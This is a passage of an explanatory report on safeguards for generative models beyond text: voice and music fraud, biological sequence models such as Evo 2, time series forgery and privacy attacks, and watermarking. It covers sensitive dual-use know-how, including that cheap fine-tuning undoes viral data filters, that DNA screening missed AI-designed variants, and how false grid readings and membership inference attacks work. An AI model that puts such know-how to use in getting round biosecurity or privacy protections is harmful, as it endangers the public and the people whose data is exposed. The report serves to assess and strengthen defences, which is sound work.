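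By withholding Voice Engine, OpenAI kept criminals from using that model, and its announcement gave banks some warning. Voice cloning still became widely available. By January 2026, anyone with a laptop could clone voices with Pocket TTS, and two months later Mistral released a hosted model that needed only a fifth as much speech as Voice Engine. OpenAI's decision gave institutions at most two years to prepare, which helped only those that changed their procedures in that time.

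### Imitation and fraud in music

Music generators such as Suno and Udio turn a written description into a complete song with vocals. People can misuse them to imitate an artist or to collect royalties for songs that nobody listens to.

In April 2023, an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song that imitated the voices of Drake and the Weeknd. Streaming services removed it after Universal Music Group complained. In September 2025, Spotify said it would allow imitations of an artist's voice only with that artist's permission. Enforcing this rule depends partly on someone noticing the imitation, which is more likely for a star with a record company than for a little-known singer.

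An artist's style is harder to protect than their voice. Suno and Udio tried to block requests that named an artist, but record companies that sued them in 2024 alleged that prompts without an artist's name could still produce songs very close to famous recordings. Developers of a stricter filter would have trouble defining where imitation begins, since musicians have always borrowed from one another and copyright does not generally cover style.

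Music generators can be used for royalty fraud without imitating anyone. Streaming services pay rights holders according to how often people play their songs, so a fraudster can upload music and have automated accounts play it. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with obtaining more than $10 million in this way. According to the indictment, the accounts played hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times. AI supplied enough music to spread the plays thinly, whereas that many plays of a few songs would have attracted attention.

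The French streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 34 percent of new music. These tracks accounted for about 0.5 percent of plays, and up to 70 percent of those plays were fraudulent. Deezer labels tracks its software identifies as AI-generated, leaves them out of its recommendations and excludes fraudulent plays from royalty payments.

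Of these measures, withholding royalties targets the fraud most directly. It depends on recognising automated listeners rather than synthetic music, so it also works against fraudsters who upload real recordings, such as the sound of rain, and does not affect honest musicians who use a generator.

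## Models of biological sequences

Models of biological sequences generate strings of letters that represent DNA or proteins. DNA has four letters, and their order encodes a cell's instructions. Proteins are chains of about 20 kinds of amino acid and carry out most of a cell's functions. Developers can train a model on these strings much as they train text models, by having it predict missing letters until it learns which sequences are likely to occur in nature.

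A generated sequence is only a text file until a laboratory makes the molecule, unlike a cloned voice, which is ready to use as soon as the model produces it. Developers, DNA suppliers and owners of sensitive data can therefore apply safeguards at different points.

### What the models are good for

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, is one of the largest of these models. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. The largest version has 40 billion weights, and the institute has published the weights, the code and the training data.

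Researchers use Evo 2 to evaluate existing DNA and generate new DNA. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an account of the model's first year, describes a team that used it to score variants of a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease, with scores that reflected how much each variant contributes to a person's risk. Another team tested the model on farm animals, where it could help breeders avoid harmful mutations.

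The institute also used Evo 2 to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria and might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Its researchers fine-tuned the model on similar phages, then tested 285 designs in the laboratory. Sixteen multiplied and slowed the growth of the target bacteria without affecting unrelated strains.

More than 94 percent of the Arc Institute's designs failed, even though specialists had chosen a genome with only 11 genes. Someone who wanted to cause harm would need the skill and equipment to make and test many designs, and would still have to produce and release one that worked. A high failure rate is less of an obstacle for a well-funded laboratory, which could test hundreds of designs, as the institute did.

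### What Evo 2's developers left out

The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals, plants and fungi) from the training data. It kept bacteriophages so the model could still learn how viral genomes work in general. EvolutionaryScale applied a similar filter to the open version of its protein model, ESM3.

The institute then checked how well Evo 2 could predict the DNA of human viruses. A common measure for this is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the letter that actually comes at position *i* in a sequence of *N* letters, then

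perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that gives all four letters of DNA the same probability has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives the correct letter a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1.

The exclusion made Evo 2 worse at predicting human viral sequences and at related tasks, such as estimating how a mutation affects a virus. Testers tried to make it generate proteins from dangerous viruses, and the institute describes the results as "effectively random". These results are good for the model as released, but anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further, and the institute does not mention testing an altered version in its account.

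### What fine-tuning brings back

Two research groups fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers had left out, and both restored some of the missing ability. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that the improvement carried over to close relatives of the viruses in the new data, but much less to distant ones. They also found that the original model's internal calculations already contained some useful information about viruses that did not show up in its outputs.

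Wei and colleagues' fine-tuned model was still not very good at estimating the effects of mutations. Its estimates came close to those of ESM-2, an older protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses, but ESM-2 is fairly weak on viral proteins.

The other group, Black and colleagues, found that their fine-tuned model predicted human viruses better than the released one. No version of Evo 2 trained without the filter exists for comparison, so neither group could measure how much of the lost ability its model regained.

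Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained ESM-2 models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. The models trained without viral proteins were worse at predicting those proteins and about as good at predicting others. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. As the unfiltered models grew, they became much better at estimating the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but the filtered models improved only about a third as much.

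The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8 percent of the collection, while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11 percent. In the second-largest models, the broad filter removed about 42 times as many proteins but had only 1.6 times the effect. A developer who wants to keep a model useful for studying plant viruses or phages would lose fairly little protection by choosing the narrow filter.

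Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability. Computing for even the largest model cost less than $80. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it might become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. They trained only one model of each kind, so the exact differences between sizes are uncertain.

Someone trying to undo O'Brien and colleagues' filter on expert biology might struggle to find good technical text, but public databases hold large numbers of viral sequences in a form suited to training. The filter on Evo 2 therefore protects mainly against people who can't or won't fine-tune a model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly concludes that such filters slow or deter misuse but don't block it, and warns that language models can help people remove them.

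### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Before filling an order, these companies can use software to compare the requested sequence with those of known toxins and pathogens, and have staff examine any match. This check does not depend on which model, if any, the customer used.

A protein design model can change much of a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its function, which makes the result harder to compare with known sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, tested how well screening software handles such changes. The researchers used openly available design tools to generate altered versions of hazardous proteins. The work took place entirely on computers.

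The team produced more than 75,000 variants, and the software missed thousands of them, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Eric Horvitz, one of the study's authors, writes in *The Paraphrase Project* that the researchers then worked with four DNA companies to update the software. The trade publication GlobalSpec reports that the updated software caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

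The software's 97 percent detection rate applies to only some of the 75,000 variants, apparently those most likely to work like the original protein. The rate is a better measure of the software than of the danger, because nobody knows how many of the 3 percent it missed would have worked. Variants that look unlike the original are harder to recognise, but they may also be less likely to function.

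The update also reached companies without anyone having to change or recall a design model. But screening protects only orders placed with companies that use it, and the software checks for similarity to proteins already known to be dangerous. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert called predicting future synthetic proteins of concern "a significant future challenge".

### How many models have safeguards

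Most developers of biological models don't report any precautions. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* examined 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found documented safeguards for 3.2 percent and documented risk assessments for 2.5 percent. Over half of the models with safeguards were leading general-purpose language models, which the survey included because they can help with biology.

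| Measure | Leading language models | Specialised biological models |
|---|---|---|
| Share with any documented safeguard | 95% | 1.4% |
| Of those, share that filter requests or outputs | 95% | 6% |
| Of those, share that filter training data | not given | 35% |

The percentages imply that about 17 specialised models have a safeguard and that about six of those filter their training data. Epoch AI did not assess whether any of these measures work.

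Many of the models could do little harm, so the low percentage is not alarming in itself. Nearly half design proteins or small molecules, often for medicine, and a model that predicts how well a drug dissolves does not need a virus filter. Epoch AI also relied on published papers, so it would have missed any safeguards that developers didn't mention. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, which describes an earlier Epoch AI count, reports that the most capable models tend to have more safeguards, so developers seem to concentrate them roughly where they matter most.

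Fine-tuning is also routine in biology. About one in five of the models, 253 in all, were made by fine-tuning an existing model, which in 58 cases was ESM-2. The skills and software needed to undo a filter are therefore widespread among honest researchers. Universities produce most of the models, and few university groups could run a monitored service as OpenAI does. Only 3.8 percent of the models are available exclusively through an API.

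### Graded access to sensitive data

Restricting access to the data that filters remove might protect models better than filtering alone, if people can undo the filtering by training on that data. More than 100 researchers endorsed the idea after a 2025 conference that marked 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter controls on data more likely to give a model dangerous abilities.

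| Level | Kind of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open to anyone |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a log of who used what |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics behave | Users with an accredited identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect humans behave | Approved uses, in a secure computing environment |
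| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Advance screening and the tightest monitoring |

At the top two levels, researchers would send their code to the data instead of downloading it. Staff or software would check the results before releasing them from the secure environment. English researchers already study health records this way, though not to train large AI models. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *Bioinfohazards* estimates that the controls would affect about 1 percent of biological data.

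Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to write the rules, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The rules would cover private companies as well as researchers with government grants. They would also have to be international, since data can move freely between countries.

The proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not withdraw the public viral sequences that people can already use to fine-tune Evo 2. It therefore does little about the weakness that the fine-tuning studies found. It could do more about measurements of how a virus behaves, which take laboratory work to produce and are much scarcer than sequences. Maiwald and colleagues' results offer some support for this, because their models needed data on a family of viruses to make good predictions about that family. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict viral traits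 from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, restricting the measurements will matter less.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) applies the same idea to the models. It sorts tools by risk and suggests how developers could verify that users are legitimate. Managed access can work only for tools whose weights are not already public.

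### What the controls could cost, and how much risk they address

The data that could help someone make a virus more dangerous can also help researchers design vaccines and track new variants. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher who otherwise praises Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal, examines how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. The proposal would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would help once officials had recognised the outbreak, but vaccine developers also rely on research from the years before an outbreak, when the restrictions would still apply.

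Past access controls have been slow. Bloomfield and colleagues note that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to consider requests for human genetic data, and that scientists have found some of their decisions arbitrary. Secure computing environments powerful enough to train AI are expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want the government to fund one that small laboratories can use. Filtering data on human viruses out of a model's training set also makes the model a poor tool for studying how those viruses evolve.

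These drawbacks are easier to justify if the models add substantially to what people can already do, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Experts who could build a dangerous virus could start from published research on natural ones, and might gain little from a model whose designs mostly fail. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, observes that catalogues record a model's size and safeguards but can't necessarily show what it enables people to do. Maiwald and colleagues make a similar point about their own tests, which measured how well a model predicts viral proteins. No established method converts such a score into an estimate of the risk of harm.

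This uncertainty favors narrow controls over having none. Restricting level 4 data can be justified even if today's models are not dangerous, because nobody can recall the data once it is public. Restricting level 1 data is harder to justify, because similar data is already available and the restriction would affect ordinary virology.

The comparison with experts also leaves out people who couldn't use a specialised model without help. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, warns that general-purpose AI agents may reduce the expertise required. These agents can already choose between several biological tools and begin to operate them. They don't do the laboratory work, and trials with novices are a better test of how much that work limits people.

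### When a general-purpose model designs proteins

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could do some of the design work themselves, producing protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes two rounds of laboratory tests.

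In the first round, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins, a common first step in developing a drug. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected candidates. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 percent) attached to their targets, with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a success rate of 19 percent, though in a separate experiment.

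The second round tested new sequences for parts of existing antibodies and similar proteins. In one set, 128 of 182 redesigned sequences attached to their targets, and in another, 179 of 272 did. These rates are much higher partly because starting from proteins that already worked made the task easier. On a computer test of structure design, OpenAI's newest internal model scored 43.7 percent and RFdiffusion scored 27.8 percent, with GPT-6.2 slightly below RFdiffusion.

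GPT-6.2 still needed specialised models for part of the work, but probably won't for long. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could already reproduce published biological AI tools when SecureBio tested it without its external filters. If a general-purpose model can rebuild a restricted tool or do the same job without it, restricting the tool protects less. Access rules would work better if they applied to any model that can perform a given task, whether or not its developer calls it a biological model.

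For now, the change could improve oversight, because OpenAI hosts GPT-6 and can monitor how people use it, whereas most specialised models have no safeguards. But a classifier trained on conversations may not recognise a hazardous protein from its amino acid sequence. OpenAI could also run the sequences its models produce through the kind of software that DNA synthesis companies use to screen orders.

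That oversight would not extend to open models. The developer of an open general-purpose model could filter its training data, but would have to look for raw sequences as well as written biology. A word search like the one O'Brien and colleagues used could easily miss a file containing only DNA letters. Fine-tuning could undo even a thorough filter, as it did for the protein models. DNA companies would still be able to screen orders, because customers have to submit the sequence whichever model designed it.

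## Time series models

DNA suppliers can check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, but nobody could write such a list for heartbeats or electricity readings, because the readings people want to forge are usually normal ones.

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time. Each step can have one value, such as a share price or a household's electricity use over 15 minutes, or several, such as the pressure, temperature and flow in an oil well. A forecaster uses the past *H* time points to predict the next *F*, as defined in *SynTSBench* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). An imputation model fills gaps where a sensor failed. A generator produces whole new series. *Closing the Loop* (Arbiv, Fadlon and Azencot, 2026) lists three uses for generated series: replacing private data, stress testing and balancing datasets in which some cases are rare.

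### Why authors answer "not applicable"

In 14 of 18 time series papers from 2025 and 2026, the answer to the NeurIPS question about safeguards for high-risk releases is "not applicable." These 18 papers are only a sample, so the proportion could be quite different across the whole field. The reasons for this answer fall into four groups.

Some authors say they release nothing powerful enough to need safeguards. Arbiv and colleagues release no general-purpose model. *StrideDiffusion* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2026) releases only code that makes existing generators faster. *PPG2ECG* (2026) says it releases no large pretrained models or clinical systems, and *Progressive Memory Transformer* (Stangeland, Köhler and colleagues, 2026) says it releases no "highly sensitive generative systems".

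Others point out that their data is already public. *SDFlow* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used standard benchmarks, and *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (2026) used public heart recordings without patients' names.

Simulated data is a third reason. *CausalCompass* (2026) contains only series from known mathematical models. Moroshan, Siems and colleagues (2025) trained the forecaster *TempoPFN* entirely on simulated series and stated that it poses no particular risk of misuse.

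The last group argues that measurements are not the kind of content people misuse. *IND-Eval* (Haugland, Gulin et al., 2026) notes that its industrial readings include no scraped human content. *Compact Latent Manifold Translation* (2026) and *VCR* (2026), which work with signals from the human body, contrast their models with language models and generators of images or deepfakes. *PhysioWave* (2025) gives no reason beyond "The paper poses no such risks."

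Each of these reasons applies to only some kinds of misuse. Simulated training data protects people's privacy, but someone could still use the model to forge meter readings. A model that can't generate faces may still reveal whose medical records it was trained on.

Three of the four papers that answer "yes" protect data about people. *OpenMHC* (2026), a collection of data from wearable devices, requires users to accept an agreement. *BACE* (2025) withholds recordings from inside human brains, and *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) restricts access to the model's weights. The fourth, *Focus, Align, and Diffuse* (2026), answers "yes" but adds, "Our experiments do not involve this aspect." *Generating Multi-Table Time Series EHR from Latent Space with Minimal Preprocessing* (2025) answers "not applicable" but cites a test of whether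 its generator leaks patients' records.

### False sensor readings

Power grid control rooms receive thousands of readings, some of them faulty, so their software checks whether the readings are consistent with each other. Suppose one line carries 100 megawatts into a substation and two others carry 60 and 40 out. If someone changes the 60 to 70, more power appears to leave than arrives, and the software flags an error. If they also change the 100 to 110, the totals match and the software flags nothing.

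In a real grid, the software finds the state of the grid, *x̂*, that best explains all the readings, *z*. A matrix *H*, which represents the physics of the grid, gives the readings that this state should produce. The software raises an alarm if the mismatch

|*z* − *Hx̂*|

is too large. This tests whether the readings are physically possible, not whether they are true. False readings pass if they describe another possible state of the grid. Liu, Ning and Reiter demonstrated this on simulated grids in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009).

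The best-known real incident is Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while replaying recordings of normal readings to the operators. Neither the laboratory work nor Stuxnet needed a generative model.

Generated sensor readings could serve an attacker better than recorded ones, because they can suit the day's weather and never repeat exactly. But the attacker would still have to break into the control network and know enough about the equipment to keep the readings consistent. Publishing a generator helps with neither, so it probably adds little risk. Operators can compare the readings with those from sensors on a separate network, or protect enough meters that an attacker can't change a consistent set of readings.

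### Imitated heartbeats, gait and typing

Some identity checks rely on how a person's body or behaviour varies over time. A wristband can recognise its wearer by their heartbeat, a phone can recognise its owner by their walk, and a bank can recognise a customer by the rhythm of their typing. Like voice checks, these systems accept a new series if it is similar enough to a stored profile.

In *Broken Hearted* (2017), Eberz and colleagues attacked the Nymi Band, a wristband that identified people by their electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The attack succeeded 81 percent of the time with recordings made on the band itself and 43 percent of the time with recordings from other heart monitors. Converting the other monitors' recordings to resemble the band's own raised their success rate to 62 percent.

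Generators might make such conversions easier. *PPG2ECG* turns a pulse signal, which many smartwatches measure with light, into an ECG. Its purpose is medical, and a generated ECG can look realistic to a doctor without containing the details that would identify the person.

People can also learn to imitate one another without a generative model. Tey, Gupta and Gao trained volunteers to copy other people's typing in *I Can Be You* (2013), and Kumar, Phoha and Jain used a treadmill to help people copy a victim's walk in *Treadmill Attack on Gait-Based Authentication Systems* (2015).

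Criminals have already used a crude imitation of human typing. In October 2025, the security company ThreatFabric described Herodotus, malware that takes over Android phones to steal from bank accounts. It enters text with random pauses of 0.3 to 3 seconds to look like a person typing. This may fool a check for automated typing, but not necessarily one that compares the typing with the customer's usual rhythm. A generator that could copy the customer's rhythm would threaten that check too.

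### Invented records

In 2023, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare used GPT-4 to invent data for a clinical trial in which one eye operation appeared better than another. Statisticians who examined the data for the journal *Nature* found signs of fabrication, including names that did not match the patients' sex and too many ages ending in 7 or 8. A generator trained on hospital records might avoid some of these mistakes, since it is designed to reproduce the relationships between measurements.

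Cases of suspect or invented records are older than these tools, and the following two did not depend on a generative model. In 2020, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted papers based on hospital data from Surgisphere after the company refused to give auditors the full dataset. Bernard Madoff's firm sent investors statements of trades that never took place, until the fraud collapsed in 2008.

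Better generators make fabricated data harder to detect from the numbers alone, so reviewers need evidence from other sources. A journal can ask the hospital whether the patients existed, and an auditor can ask the bank whether it holds the investments.

### Was this person in the training data?

Leakage harms the people whose data trained the model. In membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's record works out whether the developer used it for training. The attacker can then learn something new about that person, such as their diagnosis if the developer trained only on patients with one disease. Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* that this could affect a person's future employment.

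The attack exploits overfitting, in which a model fits its training records more closely than other records of the same kind. An attacker can measure how close a record is to a generator's outputs. But a typical patient's record will be close to many outputs even if the developer never used it. A better attack divides how often the generator produces records like *x* by how common they are among real people:

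score(*x*) = *P*_G(*x*) / *P*_R(*x*)

A high score suggests that the generator learned from *x*. The attacker estimates the denominator from other real data.

Zhumagambetov and colleagues trained four generators on up to about 21,000 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. Each stay included nine series, such as heart rate and blood pressure. They tried a range of attacks on the synthetic records and measured success by AUROC, the probability that an attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random record not used in training, which is 0.5 for guessing.

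No attack did better than guessing against generators trained on more than 500 hospital stays. Several attacks worked when there were fewer stays, especially against the generator Diffusion-TS. Data from other hospitals helped the attackers about as much as data from the same hospital.

Zhumagambetov and colleagues conclude that synthetic records can count as anonymous under conditions that developers can check. This conclusion is more reassuring for a hospital that publishes synthetic records than for one that publishes the generator. The researchers excluded attacks that use the generator's weights because developers can easily keep weights private, but an open release makes them public. Two of the attacks they tested also performed poorly when given the real training data instead of synthetic records, so their failure on synthetic records is weak evidence of privacy. An average attack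 score near 0.5 can also hide a few patients whose unusual records make them easy to identify.

Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, found much more leakage from forecasters of brain waves and household electricity use. Their attacker could query the forecaster but not see its weights. The attacker trained 64 similar models to learn how forecasts differ between people inside and outside the training data. The attack was stronger when some of these models were trained on the targeted people's data. The table gives the best result of any attack on N-HiTS, the more accurate of the two forecasters.

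| Data | Did practice models include the targets? | Single records identified, with 0.1% false alarms | People identified, with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain waves | Yes | 23% | 100% |
| Brain waves | No | 2% | 42% |
| Electricity use | Yes | 7% | 73% |
| Electricity use | No | 0.9% | 13% |

People were much easier to identify than single records because each person supplied 14,881 overlapping stretches of data, and the weak evidence from each stretch adds up. If every stretch multiplied the odds of membership by 1.01 and the stretches were independent, 1,000 of them would multiply the odds by about 21,000. Overlapping stretches are far from independent, so the real gain is smaller.

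Each forecaster was trained on data from only 20 people, so the percentages varied a lot between runs. Leakage fell as Johansson and colleagues added more people to the training data. The 20 people supplied nearly 300,000 records, far more than the 500 stays that were enough to make the attacks on the hospital generators fail. Developers should therefore judge whether a dataset is large enough by the number of people in it, not the number of records.

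Models that fill gaps in time series can also reveal their training data. Taleb, Gazeau and Laurent (2025), in *A new membership inference attack that spots memorization*, compared a model's error on each record with that of a reference model to infer whether the record was in the training data. The comparison improved the attack's AUROC by about 40 percent on average. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) also tests whether an attacker can infer that a hidden part of a series contains a peak. In household electricity data, a peak might reveal when someone was at home.

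These are all laboratory results, and confirmed leaks from a published time series model are hard to find. However, patients have been identified from ordinary medical records. Zhumagambetov and colleagues recount how Latanya Sweeney matched news stories with hospital records that Washington State had released without names. She identified 35 patients from 81 stories, and the state later restricted access to the records. Removing names, as publishers of many public heart and hospital datasets do, is therefore not enough to make the data anonymous.

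### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a person from a model, even with an attack that nobody has invented yet. Let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness, *D* a dataset, and *D′* the same dataset without one person's data. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set *S* of possible results,

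P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The same must hold with *D* and *D′* exchanged. Training must be almost as likely to produce any given model without that person's data as with it. A smaller ε gives more privacy. δ is a small allowance for failure, which developers usually set well below one divided by the number of people in the data.

When ε = 1, and ignoring δ, any result is at most e^ε ≈ 2.72 times as likely with a person's data as without it. An attacker who was 50 percent sure that the person was in the data could become at most 73 percent sure, and one who was 1 percent sure could become at most 2.7 percent sure.

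When ε = 8, the factor is about 2,980, so a probability of 50 percent could become 99.97 percent. Such a guarantee allows almost any leak. Zhumagambetov and colleagues describe synthetic financial data, supposedly made with ε = 8, in which researchers found real names, phone numbers and email addresses. Cynthia Dwork, who co-invented differential privacy, suggested values of ε between 0.01 and about 1.1.

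Developers also have to decide whether the guarantee covers each person or only each record. If *D′* leaves out one record, the guarantee weakens with every record a person contributes. With ε = 1 per record, someone with 100 records may have only the protection of ε = 100, which is practically none. This matters a great deal for time series because a single wearable device can supply thousands of records.

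Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much each example can change the model and adding random noise during training. The noise makes the model less accurate. For example, if a hospital publishes its patients' average heart rate and treats every rate as lying between 40 and 200 beats per minute, one patient among *n* can change the average by at most 160/*n*. A standard method adds noise with an average size of 160/(*n*ε), where ε is the privacy parameter. With ε = 1, that is 1.6 beats per minute for 100 patients and 0.016 for 10,000.

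A generator has to learn much more than one average. If the hospital divided ε = 1 equally among 1,000 such statistics, the noise in each would average 16 beats even with 10,000 patients. Modern methods use the privacy budget more efficiently than this, but rare heart rhythms still lose the most accuracy because so few patients have them.

Zhumagambetov and colleagues argue that existing methods would make their generators less useful without improving privacy, but they did not train private versions to measure the loss of usefulness. Their argument also relies on the failure of today's attacks, and they expect the safety margin to shrink as attacks improve.

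### Why content filters have little to check

A saboteur and an engineer testing an alarm might both want synthetic readings that show a pump working normally. The two sets of readings could be identical, so a filter that checks outputs might not be able to tell them apart. Many time series generators also start from random numbers instead of a written request, so there is no text for a filter to check.

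Filtering the training data doesn't help much against forgery, because honest users also need the model to reproduce normal behaviour, just as they need a text model to have ordinary writing skills. A hosted service could watch for suspicious accounts, but it would have little evidence for identifying them if it received only numbers.

Safeguards work better at the source of the data and at the system that receives the output. Developers and data owners can decide whose measurements to use and who gets access to the resulting model. A bank, hospital or control room can ask for evidence other than the series itself.

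### Three release decisions

Suppose a university group wants to publish a model that generates patterns of electricity demand and was trained only on simulated data. Membership inference cannot reveal which households were in the training data, because none were. The group should still explain how it designed the simulation, since simulations can be fitted to real data. Haugland and colleagues, for example, adjusted a simulator to resemble readings from offshore oil wells. Statistics from a few wells do not threaten anyone's privacy, but a simulation closely fitted to ten real homes might reproduce the residents' habits.

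Training on simulated data does not have to make a model much worse. Moroshan and colleagues' forecaster did better on a standard benchmark than most models trained on real data. Haugland and colleagues' adjustment improved forecasts for the wells but raised the error on a set of general tasks from 0.79 to 1.14, where 1 is the error of a very simple forecast. An equal mixture of the adjusted and original simulations gave the best forecasts for the wells and an error of 0.83 on the general tasks.

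The group can reasonably publish the weights, as long as it leaves out the layout of any real grid. The model would give a forger little that public demand data doesn't already provide. "Not applicable" would be a fair answer to NeurIPS, preferably with this explanation.

A heartbeat generator trained on hospital records needs more care, and its developer has to follow the conditions attached to the data. *CovNovBench* (2026), for example, does not redistribute the hospital records it uses, which remain under the access controls of PhysioNet, a repository for medical data. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models* similarly restricts its model's weights to researchers with the same data licence. This is a sensible default, because the weights may retain information about patients.

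*OpenMHC* lets researchers train generative models only if nobody can obtain or recreate the data from them. *TimeCap* (2026), which uses the same collection, acknowledges that its safeguards rely on agreements and "cannot technically prevent misuse". The developer should therefore also test whether the model leaks its training data. The tests should combine all recordings from each patient, use the model's weights, and examine patients with rare conditions separately.

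If the generator passes, the hospital could publish synthetic heartbeats and keep the weights under licence. Zhumagambetov and colleagues are more cautious and plan to store their synthetic data under MIMIC-IV's usage agreement. A hospital that wants to publish the weights has a stronger reason to use differential privacy despite its drawbacks, because it can't recall the weights if someone invents a better attack.

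The third model generates typing rhythms and was trained on recordings of volunteers. Their data needs the same protection from leakage as the patients' data, but the model mainly endangers people who never took part. A version that produces typical human typing would mostly help automated programs look human, which Herodotus already attempts with random pauses. One that can imitate a particular person from a sample of their typing is more dangerous, and any website can easily collect samples by recording the timing of what visitors type.

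The developer could publish the first version and withhold the part that copies individuals, as Mistral did with its voice encoder. Researchers who test identity checks could apply for the full model, and the companies that sell those checks should get time to respond before any wider release. Banks can require a cryptographic key stored on the customer's phone before a large transfer, since copying someone's typing does not reproduce the key. The authors should answer "yes" to the NeurIPS question, even though none of the question's examples resembles their model.

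## Watermarks, provenance records and detection

A bank that suspects a forged typing rhythm can ask for a key stored on the customer's phone, but someone who sees a photograph online rarely has a second source to check. Developers therefore try to show where a file came from by hiding a watermark in the content or attaching a signed record to the file. Other people can use a detector to look for traces of generation. These methods help people who might otherwise be deceived, but do little for someone depicted in a sexual deepfake.

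### What each method proves

A developer watermarks a model's output by altering it slightly in a pattern set by a secret key. Software with the key can later test for that pattern. A match is good evidence that the developer's model produced or edited at least part of the content, although a skilled forger can sometimes copy a watermark onto genuine material.

A signed record states where a file came from. Under the C2PA standard, which Black Forest Labs uses for its hosted image generator, the software that makes a file writes down facts such as the model's name. It then hashes the content and signs the hash and those facts with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and recompute the hash to see whether the content has changed.

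The signature proves who made the statement and that the file has not changed, but not that the statement is true. For example, a camera can sign a real photograph of a screen showing a fake. The record also disappears if someone takes a screenshot or a website converts the file.

A detector works without the developer's cooperation. It is a classifier trained on generated and recorded material, and it estimates which of the two a new file resembles. A new generator may leave traces that were absent from the detector's training data.

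| Method | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A particular company's model probably took part | Little: another model may have made it, or editing may have removed the mark |
| Signed record | Who signed the file, and that nobody has changed it since | Nothing: most genuine photographs have no record either |
| Detector | The file resembles generated examples | The file resembles recorded examples |

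### How much room the data leaves

A colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million numbers, each between 0 and 255. A developer can mark the picture by adding 1 to about half of them and subtracting 1 from the rest, in a pattern that depends on the key. Nobody would see the difference. To find the mark, the detector subtracts the picture's average value from each number, multiplies each result by +1 or −1 according to the pattern, and averages the products.

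This average is close to 0 without the mark and close to 1 with it. If the numbers in the picture typically vary by 50, chance moves the average by only about 50/√3,100,000, or 0.028, so the mark's effect is about 35 times as large. Modern methods are more elaborate because cropping or resizing the picture would shift the pattern out of place, but they also benefit from this large margin over chance. Sound also provides many numbers to mark, since one second of speech can contain 24,000.

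A 200-word message contains only about 200 word choices, and a reader can see every one. Many of the words can't be replaced without changing the meaning.

Most amino acids can be encoded by several codons (three-letter DNA sequences), so a developer could hide a watermark in the choice of codons without changing the protein. But laboratories routinely change codons to suit the organism that will make the protein, which could erase the watermark. In time series, a developer could hide a watermark in the last digits of noisy readings, but rounding would remove it. Sensors that digitally sign their readings would give a control room better evidence that the data is authentic.

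### A text watermark step by step

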